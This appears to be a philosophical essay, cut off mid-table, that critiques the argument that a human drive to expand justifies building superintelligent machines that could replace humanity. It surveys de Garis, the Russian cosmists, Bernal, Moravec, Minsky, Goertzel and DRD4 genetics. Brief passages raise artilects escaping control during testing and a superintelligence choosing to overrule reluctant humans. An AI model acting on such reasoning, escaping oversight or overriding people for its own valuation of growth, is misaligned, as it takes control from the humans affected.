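# Does a human drive for expansion justify building machines that could supersede humanity?

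## What is the argument from human striving?

The argument from human striving holds that people are by nature explorers and builders who push past whatever limits they meet, and that this nature permits or even obliges them to build machines greater than themselves. Its defenders accept that the machines might then take humanity's place. The Russian cosmists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries already saw expansion as a human calling, and gave humanity the task of mastering nature, death and space. Transhumanists, who think that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, took up a similar theme. More recent adherents include supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI and civilisation to grow as fast as possible, and AI successionists, who think AI should inherit the future from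 humanity even if humans lose power or die out.

"Expansion" in this debate means growth in a civilisation's territory, energy use, knowledge or power, on Earth or in space. A "drive for expansion" is a supposed inborn human tendency to explore, strive and grow beyond present limits. A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks. To supersede humanity is to replace it as the dominant intelligence, whether humans survive without power or die out.

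### De Garis's reasoning

Hugo de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, named the argument and stated it most plainly. De Garis, who has a doctorate in AI, spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to evolve an artificial brain out of neural-network circuits. He later directed the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University in China and retired in 2010, according to Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*. His book is about whether humanity should build "artilects", his contraction of "artificial intellects", by which he means machines at least trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than humans.

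He begins by observing that people want to climb higher peaks, run faster, cure worse diseases and know more than anyone before them. He attributes this striving to evolution. Chimpanzees are curious, and humans, especially children and scientists, are even more so. An ape or early human that explored its surroundings learned their dangers and rewards sooner than one that stayed put, so it was more likely to survive. On this account, curiosity and striving are now part of the human genetic inheritance.

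De Garis acknowledges that exploring can kill explorers, for example by eating arsenic before anyone knew it was poisonous. He replies that the victim's neighbours, who carried the same genes for curiosity, learned from the death. This is a reasonable sketch of how a dangerous trait might persist, but it works only if some neighbours survive. A discovery that killed the whole band would have taught nobody anything, and de Garis thinks artilects could endanger the whole species.

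He next gives examples from history. Early humans left Africa, spread across the continents and built boats that they steered by the stars. Their descendants crossed the oceans and, in the twentieth century, landed on the Moon. He says Edmund Hillary had to climb Everest because the challenge was there and because better equipment and organisation had made the climb possible. He suggests that people will feel the same pull to build artilects once engineers know how. The migration from Africa fits the thesis less well than some of the other examples, because he himself gives its motive as food and fresh territory, and people who move on because they are hungry are not obviously striving for anything beyond food.

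The last step of the argument is a forecast that humanity will need a major new goal. Economic growth compounds, so de Garis expects the whole planet to become affluent within the century. He also expects global television to spread English everywhere, cultures to converge, and trust to grow until a world government can form and spend the arms budgets on living standards. He predicts that a "global ennui" will then set in. He thinks building artilects would suit as the new goal because it matches the skills people will have by then, concerns everyone on Earth and is feasible this century. Boredom would give a rich world a reason to take up *some* great project, but he does not explain why it has to be this one. He mentions Mars and the cure of disease as things people already strive for, but never says why they would fail to keep humanity occupied.

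From all this he concludes that it will be almost impossible for humanity not to build artilects. In a later paper, also called *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis cut the argument down to four sentences. He argues that curiosity and striving are in the genes, that people will therefore choose to build godlike machines, and that "it would run counter to human nature not to do it." This version omits the world of bored millionaires and relies only on the inference from human nature.

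### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expects humanity to split into camps over whether to build artilects. Cosmists want to build them and accept the risk that they will exterminate humanity. (The capital letter distinguishes this camp from the Russian cosmists.) Terrans oppose building artilects because of that risk. A smaller group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding artificial components to their own brains.

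De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, thinks it naive to expect the Cyborg position to end the quarrel by having everyone join the superior species. That would work only if all human beings changed at the same rate, and many would refuse to change at all. He also doubts that much of the person would be left. He estimates that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each handling about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. A few cubic centimetres of future circuitry, with one bit stored on each of some 10²⁴ atoms and each atom switching 10¹⁵ times a second, would handle 10³⁹. The original brain would then do about one part in 10²³ of the processing, and a Terran would see only an "artilect in human disguise". These figures extrapolate chip progress to one bit per atom by about 2020, a level memory chips have not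 reached. De Garis also concedes that switching speed is not the same thing as intelligence. But even with far smaller numbers, if the added part did nearly all the thinking, it would be hard to say in what sense the human being remained.

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments, ordered from what he considers the strongest to the weakest, and human striving is the fourth. The first, the "big picture" argument, is that a human life of eighty years is trivial beside a universe billions of years old, whereas an immortal artilect could travel through that universe and come to understand it. In the "scientific religion" argument, he proposes Cosmism as an object of awe for people who cannot believe in the traditional faiths. The argument from "building artilect gods" is that artilects would have such magnificent knowledge and power that creating them would justify both a lifetime's devotion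 and the danger. "Economic momentum" means that once artificial brains support the world's largest industry, too many fortunes and livelihoods will depend on them for anyone to stop it. "Military momentum" means that no great power will let a rival get ahead in intelligent weapons. He calls the two momentum arguments passive, because they would help the Cosmists whether or not any Cosmist made them. Economic and military momentum might cause artilects to be built, but that gives nobody a reason to welcome them.

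De Garis gives the Terrans their own chapter and writes it with some sympathy. Their main reply is self-defence. A jury will not convict someone who shoots a burglar in the act of murdering the family, and by the same reasoning Terrans may stop people who endanger the whole species, if necessary by killing them. The comparison is loose because the burglar is already killing, whereas the Cosmist is exposing others to a risk of unknown size. This difference weakens the case for shooting the Cosmist but not the case for objecting.

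A better Terran argument rests on how de Garis expected engineers to build these machines. In what he calls evolutionary engineering, the engineer starts with a population of circuits, scores how well each one performs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Because nobody has to understand the circuits, the method can produce ones too complicated for any person to design. But then no one can work out from an artilect's structure how it will regard human beings. Terrans will therefore reject any figure Cosmists offer for the risk. They will also reject the proposal to test early artilects in the factory, since a machine of human intelligence or more might escape control during the test. De Garis thinks Cosmists will find this argument very hard to answer.

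The remaining replies are that Terrans will recoil from both artilects and Cyborgs as alien, and will resent Cosmists for risking lives that are not theirs to risk. Moving the work to a distant space colony would not settle that complaint, because artilects could come back. In the 2008 paper, de Garis adds that Terrans have a motive to strike first, because if they wait too long they will face opponents they cannot beat. He expects the resulting war to kill billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

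People who give these replies don't deny that humans strive, and one reply uses the Cosmists' own method of explaining an impulse by its evolutionary origin. De Garis thinks fear of the unfamiliar, like curiosity, is probably genetic, because ancestors who were frightened by a strange animal in the cave tended to live longer. Yet he introduces the argument from fear as one of the Terrans' more irrational ones, while he treats curiosity as a sign of where humanity ought to be heading. Whether or not an evolutionary origin is a reason to act on an impulse, the same standard applies to the Terrans' fear and the Cosmists' curiosity, so de Garis needs some other reason to prefer curiosity.

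### A Cosmist who dreads Cosmism

"Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," de Garis writes in the book, and the same year he judged the extermination of humanity a lesser tragedy than never seeing artilects born. He grants that this sounds monstrous. He also describes a recurrent nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants, and recalls that the Nazis gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He would be proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but is horrified by the thought of being the "father of gigadeath." He describes himself as privately a Cosmist and publicly a Terran. He wrote the book to raise the alarm, so that humanity could stop people like him if it wished. He reports that audiences at his talks split about evenly, and that many individuals are torn themselves.

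De Garis nevertheless kept working because he thought, in 2001, that human-level machines were decades off. He expected artificial brains to do dull and dangerous jobs and cause little harm for the next thirty or forty years, and he thought the decision would fall to his grandchildren's generation.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 make that timetable look less comfortable. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported the AI developer's own estimate that its Claude model "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, to 46%, though humans were still central to the work. Results were weaker on a harder test in Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*,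 which asked recent models to discover a new training technique. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had got from theirs. AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors, and the companies using them must decide how much more to hand over, though none of these figures shows that machines able to supersede humanity will follow.

### Will build, and may build

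De Garis introduces the striving argument as one that Cosmists will use to "justify" the creation of artilects. A few paragraphs later he asks whether their creation is inevitable and whether people can help themselves. He has moved from a moral claim, that human beings may or should build these machines, to a prediction, that people, being what they are, will build them.

Whether people will build machines that could supersede humanity is a separate question from whether it is permissible to build them. Anyone can confidently predict that people will go on cheating their business partners, but that does not make cheating permissible, and many things are permissible that no one will ever do. De Garis would need psychology, economics and some account of how governments behave to support the prediction, but to support the permission he would need a reason why people who do not want to run the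 risk should have to put up with it.

The two claims are also in tension. If humanity cannot refrain, there is little point in asking it to decide, yet de Garis wrote his book to give it the chance to decide. The same tension appears in the shorter paper, where de Garis calls the building of artilects inevitable "because we will choose to do it". A foreseeable choice is still a choice. A doctor may know that a patient will go back to smoking, but the patient can still ask whether he should. If people were literally unable to stop themselves, that might excuse them afterwards, but it would not show that they had done well.

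What de Garis leaves out is the link from the drive to the permission. With that link supplied, the moral version of the argument has four premises:

1. Human beings have an inborn drive to expand.
2. This drive gives them a reason to act on it, or at least a permission.
3. Building machines that could supersede humanity would fulfil the drive.
4. What humanity or the universe would gain outweighs what would be lost, and outweighs the claims of those who object.

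The conclusion is that people may build such machines, even at the risk that the machines supersede them. A bolder Cosmist will replace "may" with "should". The second premise must then give people a binding reason to follow the impulse, because mere permission to follow it leaves them free to ignore it.

The premise that humans have this drive is a factual claim, which de Garis supports with a plausible story about our ancestors and some famous expeditions. Whether genetics supports the story is an empirical question. He also treats several motives as one. Wanting to know what a place is like, wanting to own it and wanting to be the first to reach it are different motives, and a person may have any one of them without the others.

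The moral conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which he never states. He infers what people may do from how they are, and so crosses what philosophers call the is-ought gap, the logical gap between how things are and what someone should do. His own remarks about fear show why this inference needs an argument. People have conflicting deep-seated tendencies, and listing them does not establish which to follow.

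De Garis imagines turning himself into an artilect the size of an asteroid and acknowledges that the original "I" would be swamped. He decides that he might as well build the artilect from scratch and regard it as his child. This makes it less clear that artilects would fulfil the human drive for expansion, since a parent whose child climbs Everest has not climbed it themselves. If the drive is a desire to explore, a machine that explores in someone's place satisfies it only in an extended sense, and de Garis has to explain why that sense is good enough.

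De Garis asks the reader to imagine a visitor with godlike powers who comes to Earth three billion years ago, when all life is bacterial, and alters the bacteria so that they can never give rise to multicellular life. Plants, animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth would never exist. He argues that if this would have been a tragedy, so would a human decision never to build artilects, whose equivalent of the Ninth people are too limited to imagine. The example is forceful, but the choice of bacteria makes his case easier. Unlike the humans whom artilects might displace, bacteria have no plans to frustrate and cannot object. They also survived the rise of multicellular life.

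This last defence of artilects does not depend on a human drive. If a mind that far above the human level is worth what de Garis thinks it is, it would be worth just as much if a species with no drive to expand had built it. The big-picture and god-building arguments don't depend on the drive either. Refuting the striving argument therefore does not refute Cosmism, but a Cosmist who falls back on the value of artilects has given up the claim that human nature justifies building them.

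### What "supersede" covers

De Garis usually has extermination in mind when he discusses the risk, but his descriptions cover three outcomes. The mildest is loss of control, in which humans become what he calls the "Number 2 species". They live on, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide what happens to the world. Another is marginal survival, in which artilects go off in search of bigger things and ignore people, or leave them whatever space and resources the artilects do not want. Humans would then be roughly in the position of wild animals on a planet that humans run. The worst is extinction, either because artilects regard humans as pests or because they do not care whether humans survive.

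The strength of the premises depends on whether the outcome is loss of control, marginal survival or extinction. After a loss of control, people might still travel, learn and settle other planets, though they would not be in charge, so the claim that the drive has found an outlet has some merit. Under marginal survival, the expansion continues elsewhere without them. After extinction, nobody is left to have the drive, and a Cosmist has to argue that events in which no human takes part can fulfill a human impulse. The outcomes also differ in how much humanity loses. Someone might accept a comfortable but subordinate position in exchange for cures and discoveries and still refuse any risk of extinction. Such a person is neither a Cosmist nor a Terran in de Garis's sense.

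His bacteria fit the middle case. They lost whatever dominance they had and the newcomers ate them in enormous numbers, but they remain abundant. The example may persuade a reader that such a displacement was worth it, but it does not give comparable support to an experiment that could leave no humans at all.

It would help the Cosmists' case a good deal if builders could choose the mildest outcome in advance. The Terran argument from unpredictable complexity, which de Garis himself finds very hard to answer, is a reason to think they cannot. People also could not count on correcting the result later, because a humanity that had lost control would have no say in whether it survived marginally or went extinct.

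## What did Russian cosmists and transhumanists want expansion for?

De Garis thought that building greater minds might displace or destroy humanity, and he was prepared to accept that. Others wanted humanity to spread through the universe for the sake of human beings, so an expansion that eliminated human beings would have defeated their purpose. The Russian cosmists had already disagreed about this. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, wanted people to settle other planets so that nobody would ever have to make way for anyone else. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the rocket pioneer, approved of advanced civilisations clearing whole planets of inferior life.

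In *The Russian Cosmists*, Young (2012) puts Fedorov at the head of the movement and divides later figures into religious and scientific Cosmists, placing Tsiolkovsky among the scientific ones. Young admires the boldness of these thinkers, but he warns that some people would call them "kooky" and does not urge his friends to live by their ideas.

### Room for the dead

The encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* explains that Fedorov believed people cannot treat each other as brothers while each generation lives by devouring and expelling the one before. Preaching kindness could not change this, in his view, because it is a law of nature that people die and others take what they leave. He therefore thought that morality required conquering death by regulating both natural forces and the processes of the human body. He also found ordinary altruism incomplete, because if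 some people sacrifice themselves, others have to remain selfish enough to accept the sacrifice.

Fedorov's "common task" for humanity was to bring back every ancestor. Making only the living immortal would not have satisfied him, since they would then enjoy forever what all the dead had worked for. Dobieszewski notes that Fedorov distinguished the Russian word *voskresenie*, the resurrection that God brings about for man, from *voskreshenie*, the raising of the dead that God accomplishes through man. In Fedorov's view, Christ calls on people to raise their own ancestors as he raised Lazarus.

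Fedorov's plan included space travel for practical reasons. According to Atlas Obscura, he proposed expeditions to look for particles that had once belonged to the dead. The billions of people whom science brought back would also need more room than Earth had. His ambitions for humanity were as large as anything in de Garis, but his whole plan was for people. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Fedorov; Humans Were Created To Be The Heavenly Powers* reproduces a passage in which he claims that God made human beings to replace the fallen angels and govern the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* describes the plan's aim as a heaven that everyone who ever lived would share, and treats building it as a moral obligation.

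Fedorov's view is compatible with very powerful machines. A superintelligence that could trace the scattered particles of the dead would be a great help in resurrecting them. But his argument excludes a machine that replaces people, because others would then fill the planets and the dead would not be resurrected.

Many readers dismiss Fedorov's plan to raise the dead as an impossible fantasy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its harshest critics were Christian thinkers, such as Florovsky and Ustryalov, while some materialists were quite friendly to it. Matter passes from one body to another, so two ancestors might need the same atoms, and a body made of the right atoms would not obviously be the right person. If nobody can raise the dead, Fedorov's main reason for going into space disappears. His complaint about generations remains, because he thought it wrong to build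 a future on people who have had to make way for it, and that would be wrong whether or not anyone could put it right afterwards.

### Weeding the planets

Tsiolkovsky had studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked, and he too wanted a universe without suffering, but he had a very different way of getting there. In *The Will of the Universe*, Tsiolkovsky (1928) counts about a billion solar systems in the Milky Way and a million galaxies like it, and concludes that a million billion planets are fit for perfected life. Life did not begin on all of them at once, so he reasons that some must be far ahead of Earth. Their inhabitants remember how much pain evolution caused them and want to spare other worlds the same, so they eliminate undeveloped life wherever they find it and settle their own offspring there, as a gardener pulls up weeds and plants vegetables.

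Tsiolkovsky discusses cruelty in *The Cosmic Philosophy* (1981), an essay he wrote in 1935, a few months before he died. If the visitors left a primitive planet alone, its animals would go on destroying each other for millions of years. The visitors end this in a few years, or even days, by killing the animals as painlessly as possible and replacing them with happy, intelligent beings. He reckons that the new life is millions of times better than the old, and he thinks this settles the matter.

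The animals still seem to lose by this, and Tsiolkovsky's answer depends on an unusual theory about what lives and feels. He thinks every atom belongs to a living creature at some time. Between lives it is part of a rock or a star and notices nothing, so a gap of billions of years seems to take no time and its separate lives run together into one. He also thinks advanced beings have filled nearly the whole universe with happy creatures, so an atom released from a suffering animal will next find itself in a happy one. Tsiolkovsky called this "scientific immortality" and preferred it to the mystics' version, in which wolves remain wolves and thieves remain thieves.

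Tsiolkovsky held that no memory passes from one life to the next. He concluded that the men responsible for imperialist wars will have the same blissful future as Galileo and Copernicus, and that kinship means nothing beyond the grave. For Fedorov, kinship with the dead was the reason for expansion. Tsiolkovsky was not quite comfortable with his own conclusion. Near the end of the essay, he observes that people still pray for their dead parents, spouses and children. He says this is pointless according to science, but that science is not finished, and he does not rule out that they are right.

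His defence of the killing depends on his view of atoms. He compares Earth's suffering to one second of agony in a long and happy life. A person can accept a bad second because the same person has the good years. A gazelle that dies in pain gets nothing from the happiness of some other creature on another planet, unless the gazelle's atoms are what matters and they go on to something better. Most people who fear death would not be comforted to hear that their atoms will have a better future.

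Tsiolkovsky also has to explain why nobody has weeded Earth. He suggests that advanced worlds sometimes decline and need fresh stock, so their inhabitants leave alone a few young planets that might produce unusual life, including Earth. This is ingenious, but it makes the weeding look reckless, because the visitors have to judge from primitive animals whether a planet's remote descendants would be worth having. Tsiolkovsky himself says that some late planets will produce better life than the visitors' own. If the visitors misjudge one of these planets, they kill the ancestors of beings superior to themselves and never find out.

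He expected that in another billion years nothing as imperfect as present-day people would remain on Earth. Our replacements would be our own descendants, improved over many generations and living under elected presidents. He did not consider thinking machines. But anyone who accepts his reasoning has no grounds to object if something more perfect than a human being appears, whatever its origin, so de Garis's Cosmists could use the argument almost unchanged.

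### Those who change and those who stay

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal gave much more thought to the people who would not want to be improved. His book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) begins with the practical case for leaving Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. He describes hollow globes ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids and other debris, each with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. These colonies build more globes and compete for sunlight and raw material until the pressure, or the knowledge that the Sun will one day fail, drives some colony out to the stars. He expects people will then turn the stars into efficient heat engines, which could prolong the life of the universe many millions of millions of times.

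Bernal thought that a globe in space that only kept its inhabitants alive would be hardly better than Earth, and that its real purpose was to grow and reproduce. In a note to an online edition, CRS objects that people who go into space to study the solar wind or found an anarchist commune want to do those things and have no particular wish to multiply globes. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since growth can serve many goals but is an odd goal in itself.

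Bernal gives his best answer in a later chapter, where he calls daring and experiment "the essential quality of life" and predicts that people will discover that happiness is not the purpose of life. This is an opinion about how to live, and a contented person may reasonably disagree.

The inhabitants of space would need different bodies. Bernal calls normal man "an evolutionary dead end". He allows each person sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary "larval" life, with time for dancing, poetry and love, before surgeons move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect it to new sense organs. Once a nerve can drive an electrical circuit, it can signal to another person's brain, so several brains can join into a compound mind that outlives its members. Synthetic parts gradually replace the living cells until the human inheritance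 has effectively gone, and the life that takes its place "conserves none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

Bernal supposed that only scientists, technicians and people who think like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change themselves, while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty. He thought the majority would be happy to ignore a few useful fanatics, and that if they ever realised something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to stop it. The split was held back because science needed workers and talented recruits from the general population, and because scientists felt that they belonged to humanity and served it. Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken with time, and gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

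Bernal writes that if altered and unaltered people have to share one world, the altered will be "obliged in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the unaltered. If the altered people have moved into space, they can leave Earth to the old humanity and run it as a zoo, so skilfully that the inhabitants never suspect they are being observed. Bernal remarks that this should please everybody, since the scientists get their knowledge and the humanists get the good life on Earth. But the humanists are pleased only because nobody has told them that they have lost control of the world.

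Bernal does not exactly recommend any of this. He ends by asking whether people who foresee such a future should reject it because it offends their earliest desires, or let their desires change to suit it. He also says that in getting what we want, we become different and begin to want something else, which makes the question harder. Mechanised men may therefore be delighted with what they have become, but that would give their ancestors very little help in deciding whether to begin the change.

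Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement in California, wanted individuals to decide for themselves. Early versions of his Extropian Principles, from the first half of the 1990s, listed "Boundless Expansion" alongside self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The principle included expansion into the universe, but it was mainly about giving individuals more intelligence and wisdom, an unlimited lifespan, and fewer political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what they could become. Version 3.0, in 1998, renamed it "Perpetual Progress" and added a separate principle of self-direction. By version 3.11, in 2003, More had dropped the phrase about expanding into the universe and wrote instead of growing in healthy directions. His purpose hardly changed, but the later wording makes it clearer that expanding into the universe was always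 a means to personal growth.

For More, then, humans expand by becoming something greater themselves. If a separate machine grows while its makers stay as they were, or die, nobody has transformed themselves. More would let people remain human if they prefer. But Bernal had already described how this could go wrong, with the nine-tenths ending up in a zoo even though nobody forces them to change. More supports an open society and so opposes coercion, but a right to refuse the operation gives people little protection against neighbours who have had it and now control everything else.

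### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds and expected them to displace the human race. He also imagined a robot surgeon copying a living brain into a computer, piece by piece, so that a person could join the machines. In his account, the machines' future did not depend on anyone choosing to do this.

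In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) based his forecast on a rough parallel with the evolution of animals. He compared industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s should make reptile-like senses and movement possible, and that robots would learn like mammals within the next half century. He was willing to call the eventual result either a worthy successor to humanity or a transformation of it, though the difference matters to anyone who hopes to be part of that future.

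*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post comparing Moravec with de Garis, reports that Moravec expected machines in space to leave Earth alone for a while as their own skills matured. De Garis expected the Terrans to go after them. Moravec's version is more peaceful, but the peace is temporary and the machines decide how long it lasts. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec advised people to give their mind children every advantage and to bow out when they had nothing more to contribute.

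Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted the phrase, but his *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) starts with the longer life and greater wisdom that ordinary people stand to gain. Medicine has raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which he puts at about 115 years. The brain also limits how much people can learn, and Minsky cites experiments in which nobody learned and retained more than about two bits a second for any extended period. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for a hundred years would total about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. He proposes to replace worn-out organs, then add to the brain, and finally replace it with hardware that could think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

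Up to this point the beneficiary is the person whose parts wear out. Minsky says that we would be "making ourselves into machines", and when he asks whether machines will replace us, he answers that it makes little sense to talk of "us" and "them". But he also wants to design new minds from scratch, which would be other individuals, and to decide how many there should be and what they should know. In his last paragraph he says that robots will inherit the Earth and "will be our children". Heirs normally inherit when somebody dies, and people with the option of immortality, which he promises, would not need heirs. Somebody who wants to live longer should like the first half of his article, but may get nothing out of the second.

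Minsky worried less about this because he thought traditional ethics pays too much attention to individuals. He wanted it to also consider the rights of larger things, such as cultures and sciences. If the growth of knowledge is what matters, it need not matter who has it. His audiences were harder to persuade, even of the personal benefits of longer lives. In his informal polls of several groups, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends thought they could use many centuries. This is weak evidence about humanity in general, since he does not say how he chose the groups or worded the question. Minsky found the result worrisome and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous, but they may simply have wanted something different from what he wanted.

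Minsky ends by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that we must see that their work does not end in "meaningless waste". Fedorov felt much the same obligation, but thought the only way to meet it was to bring the dead back, or at least the human dead. Minsky would meet it by continuing their work, which does nothing for the dead but may honour what they did. For Moravec and Minsky, calling the machines our children also makes it easier to accept that they will take over. But Fedorov thought that the replacement of parents by children was the original wrong, so he would have had no reason to approve even if machines do count as descendants.

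### Growth, joy and choice

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, borrowed the Russians' term "Cosmism" for a philosophy that accommodates several of these aims. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) advocates joy, growth and freedom "for oneself and all beings", along with a continual effort to understand the universe. His Cosmism is broader than de Garis's because its adherents share a set of values but could disagree about whether to risk building artilects.

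In *Joy, Growth and Choice*, written while he was drafting the book, Goertzel (2009) picked out those three values as the essential ones. He defines growth as the creation of new patterns out of old ones, and adds that he does not want stasis. A machine civilisation could grow in this sense without any humans. If growth were the only value, there would be nothing wrong with using humanity as raw material, provided that the new pattern was richer. Adding joy gives humans little more protection, because Tsiolkovsky's weeded planets are full of joy, so people who would rather not be replaced have to rely on choice.

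What happens to reluctant humans therefore depends on how much weight Goertzel gives to choice. In an earlier essay, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he named his ideal "Voluntary Joyous Growth" and called for AI that respects volition, which suggests that he gives choice considerable weight. In the Manifesto, though, he rejects axioms and asks Cosmists to keep every idea, belief and habit open to revision, and it would be hard to exempt their respect for choice. A superintelligence that sincerely valued growth, joy and choice would have a reason not to overrule reluctant humans, but it could still decide, after much thought, that an enormous gain in growth and joy justified overruling some of them.

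Goertzel does not insist on surviving as himself. In *What Is Cosmism?*, he hopes the philosophy will help people through the transition to "our next phase of being", and says that if some continuation of him exists by then, it may not regard itself as the same mind as the Ben Goertzel of about 2010. Fedorov would have counted that as another death. More's view might depend on whether Goertzel had chosen each step.

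Goertzel does not expect everyone to follow him. He and Giulio Prisco drew up Ten Cosmist Convictions, which Cannon (2010) discusses from a Mormon transhumanist's point of view in *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*. The first conviction is that humans will merge with technology, though some people may remain human while others grow into new forms of intelligence. The list also includes raising the dead by copying them into the future. Fedorov wanted to raise the dead too, but for him this was the reason to conquer the universe rather than one item in a list of ten.

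These are the purposes and outcomes side by side:

| Thinker | Purpose of expansion | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | To defeat death and house every ancestor | All live, including the dead |
| Tsiolkovsky | To fill the universe with perfect, happy life | Descendants improve until no one like us remains |
| Bernal | To keep developing, with more energy, knowledge and power | A minority change; the rest live in a zoo or shrink in number |
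| More | To let people surpass their own limits | Each person chooses whether to change |
| Moravec | To let intelligence outgrow biology | Machines take over as humanity's offspring |
| Minsky | To gain longer life and wisdom, and continue evolution's work | People become machines or leave the Earth to them |
| Goertzel | To increase joy, growth and choice | Some merge with technology; others may stay human |

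## Do human beings have an innate drive to expand?

De Garis offered an evolutionary story for the drive but did not test it. Advocates of space travel often make a similar claim, that humans have an inborn urge to explore or migrate, and their version has been examined more closely. Schwartz (2017), in *Myth-free space advocacy part I*, considers three interpretations of it. The mystical interpretation is that expansion is humanity's destiny, the cultural interpretation is that it is an essential part of human culture, and the biological interpretation is that the urge has a psychological or genetic basis. He concludes that the claim is not clearly true under any of them.

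### Destiny and culture

Fedorov's belief that God made human beings to govern the universe is a clear example of the mystical interpretation. Schwartz objects that such claims have no rational basis, so they do not belong in an evidence-based case for spaceflight. A believer may have other grounds for them, but those grounds give no reason to anyone who doesn't share her faith. De Garis meant Cosmism for unbelievers, so he can hardly rely on them.

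The cultural interpretation is more plausible, because many societies have explored. Schwartz replies that other societies have encouraged neither exploration nor migration, so these are not universal features of human life. He adds that the cultures that did explore seldom explored for its own sake.

The history of rocketry supports him about motives, even as told by Impey (2018), who believes in the urge. *Our Future Off-Earth and the Road to the Stars* holds that the urge that sent people across the Pacific in small boats is related to the drive that will take them to Mars. Yet much of Impey's account of the twentieth century is about war. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket from his aunt's farm in 1926. It flew 184 feet, and Goddard continued his work with small foundation grants because no American government agency was interested. Rocketry received large sums when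 Germany wanted missiles, and again when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted better ones.

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf distrusts this kind of account. In *Space Exploration Speaks to the Core of Who We Are* (2026), he points out that the ideas behind space travel are older than the Second World War, and he suspects that our species would eventually have gone into space anyway. He is right about the ideas, since Tsiolkovsky worked out his rocket equation in 1897 with no funding. But there could have been a few obsessed enthusiasts even if the rest of humanity didn't share their urge. Rand Simberg, who advocates developing space, has remarked that most people live out their lives within miles of where they were born (Centauri Dreams, *What Makes Us Explore?*, 2008). He recommends that advocates appeal instead to fear of space debris and greed for the metals in asteroids.

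### The dopamine gene

De Garis says that curiosity and striving are in the genes, so he needs the biological interpretation. Its defenders usually cite DRD4, a gene for a protein on nerve cells that responds to dopamine, a chemical messenger that influences motivation. The gene contains a sequence of 48 DNA letters that is repeated two to eleven times in a row, and geneticists name each version, or allele, after its number of repeats. The most common allele worldwide is 4R, and 2R and 7R make up most of the rest. The protein made from 7R responds much more weakly to dopamine than the one made from 4R. Some researchers have reported that people who carry 7R score higher on "novelty seeking", a personality trait that combines a taste for exploration with impulsiveness, extravagance and a quick temper.

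Chen and colleagues (1999), in *Population Migration and the Variation of Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Allele Frequencies*, compiled existing data on 2,320 people from 39 populations and compared the proportion of long alleles in each population with its history of movement. The correlation was 0.85 for long-distance migration in prehistoric times and 0.52 for a comparison between nomadic and settled peoples. A correlation of 0.85 is extremely high for anything to do with human behaviour, and would mean that differences in migration statistically account for about 72% of the variation in the proportion of long alleles between populations.

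But the 39 populations are not independent tests. If a small migrating band happens to include many carriers of a long allele, its descendants will take the allele wherever they settle, and each settlement will look like further evidence that migrants tend to carry it. Geneticists call such chance changes in an allele's frequency "genetic drift."

Matthews and Butler (2011), in *Novelty-seeking DRD4 polymorphisms are associated with human migration distance out-of-Africa*, tried to allow for this by estimating from genetic distances how closely the populations were related. They first tested the method on 400 neutral markers, which natural selection does not affect. On average these markers had no relation to migration distance, but individual markers often had a strong one by chance, and the correction for ancestry removed much of it. After the correction, the combined share of 2R and 7R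 still rose with distance from Africa, with a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Two other variants, in the stretch of DNA that controls the gene's activity, had no such relation. Razib Khan, who explains the method in Discover's *How the "fierce people" came to be*, became more inclined to believe that selection had acted on DRD4, but he worried that few populations had suitable data. He also doubted some of the migration routes in the model, including one that ran from the Druze to Cambodians, then to Papuans and Melanesians.

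The result looks more fragile in a smaller dataset. *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele* (Naka, Nishida and Ohashi, 2011) reports repeat counts for four well-studied samples. The last column sums the 2R and 7R counts, as Matthews and Butler did.

| Sample | 2R | 4R | 7R | 2R and 7R together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 4% | 61% | 27% | 31% |
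| Utah residents of northern and western European ancestry | 9% | 71% | 15% | 24% |
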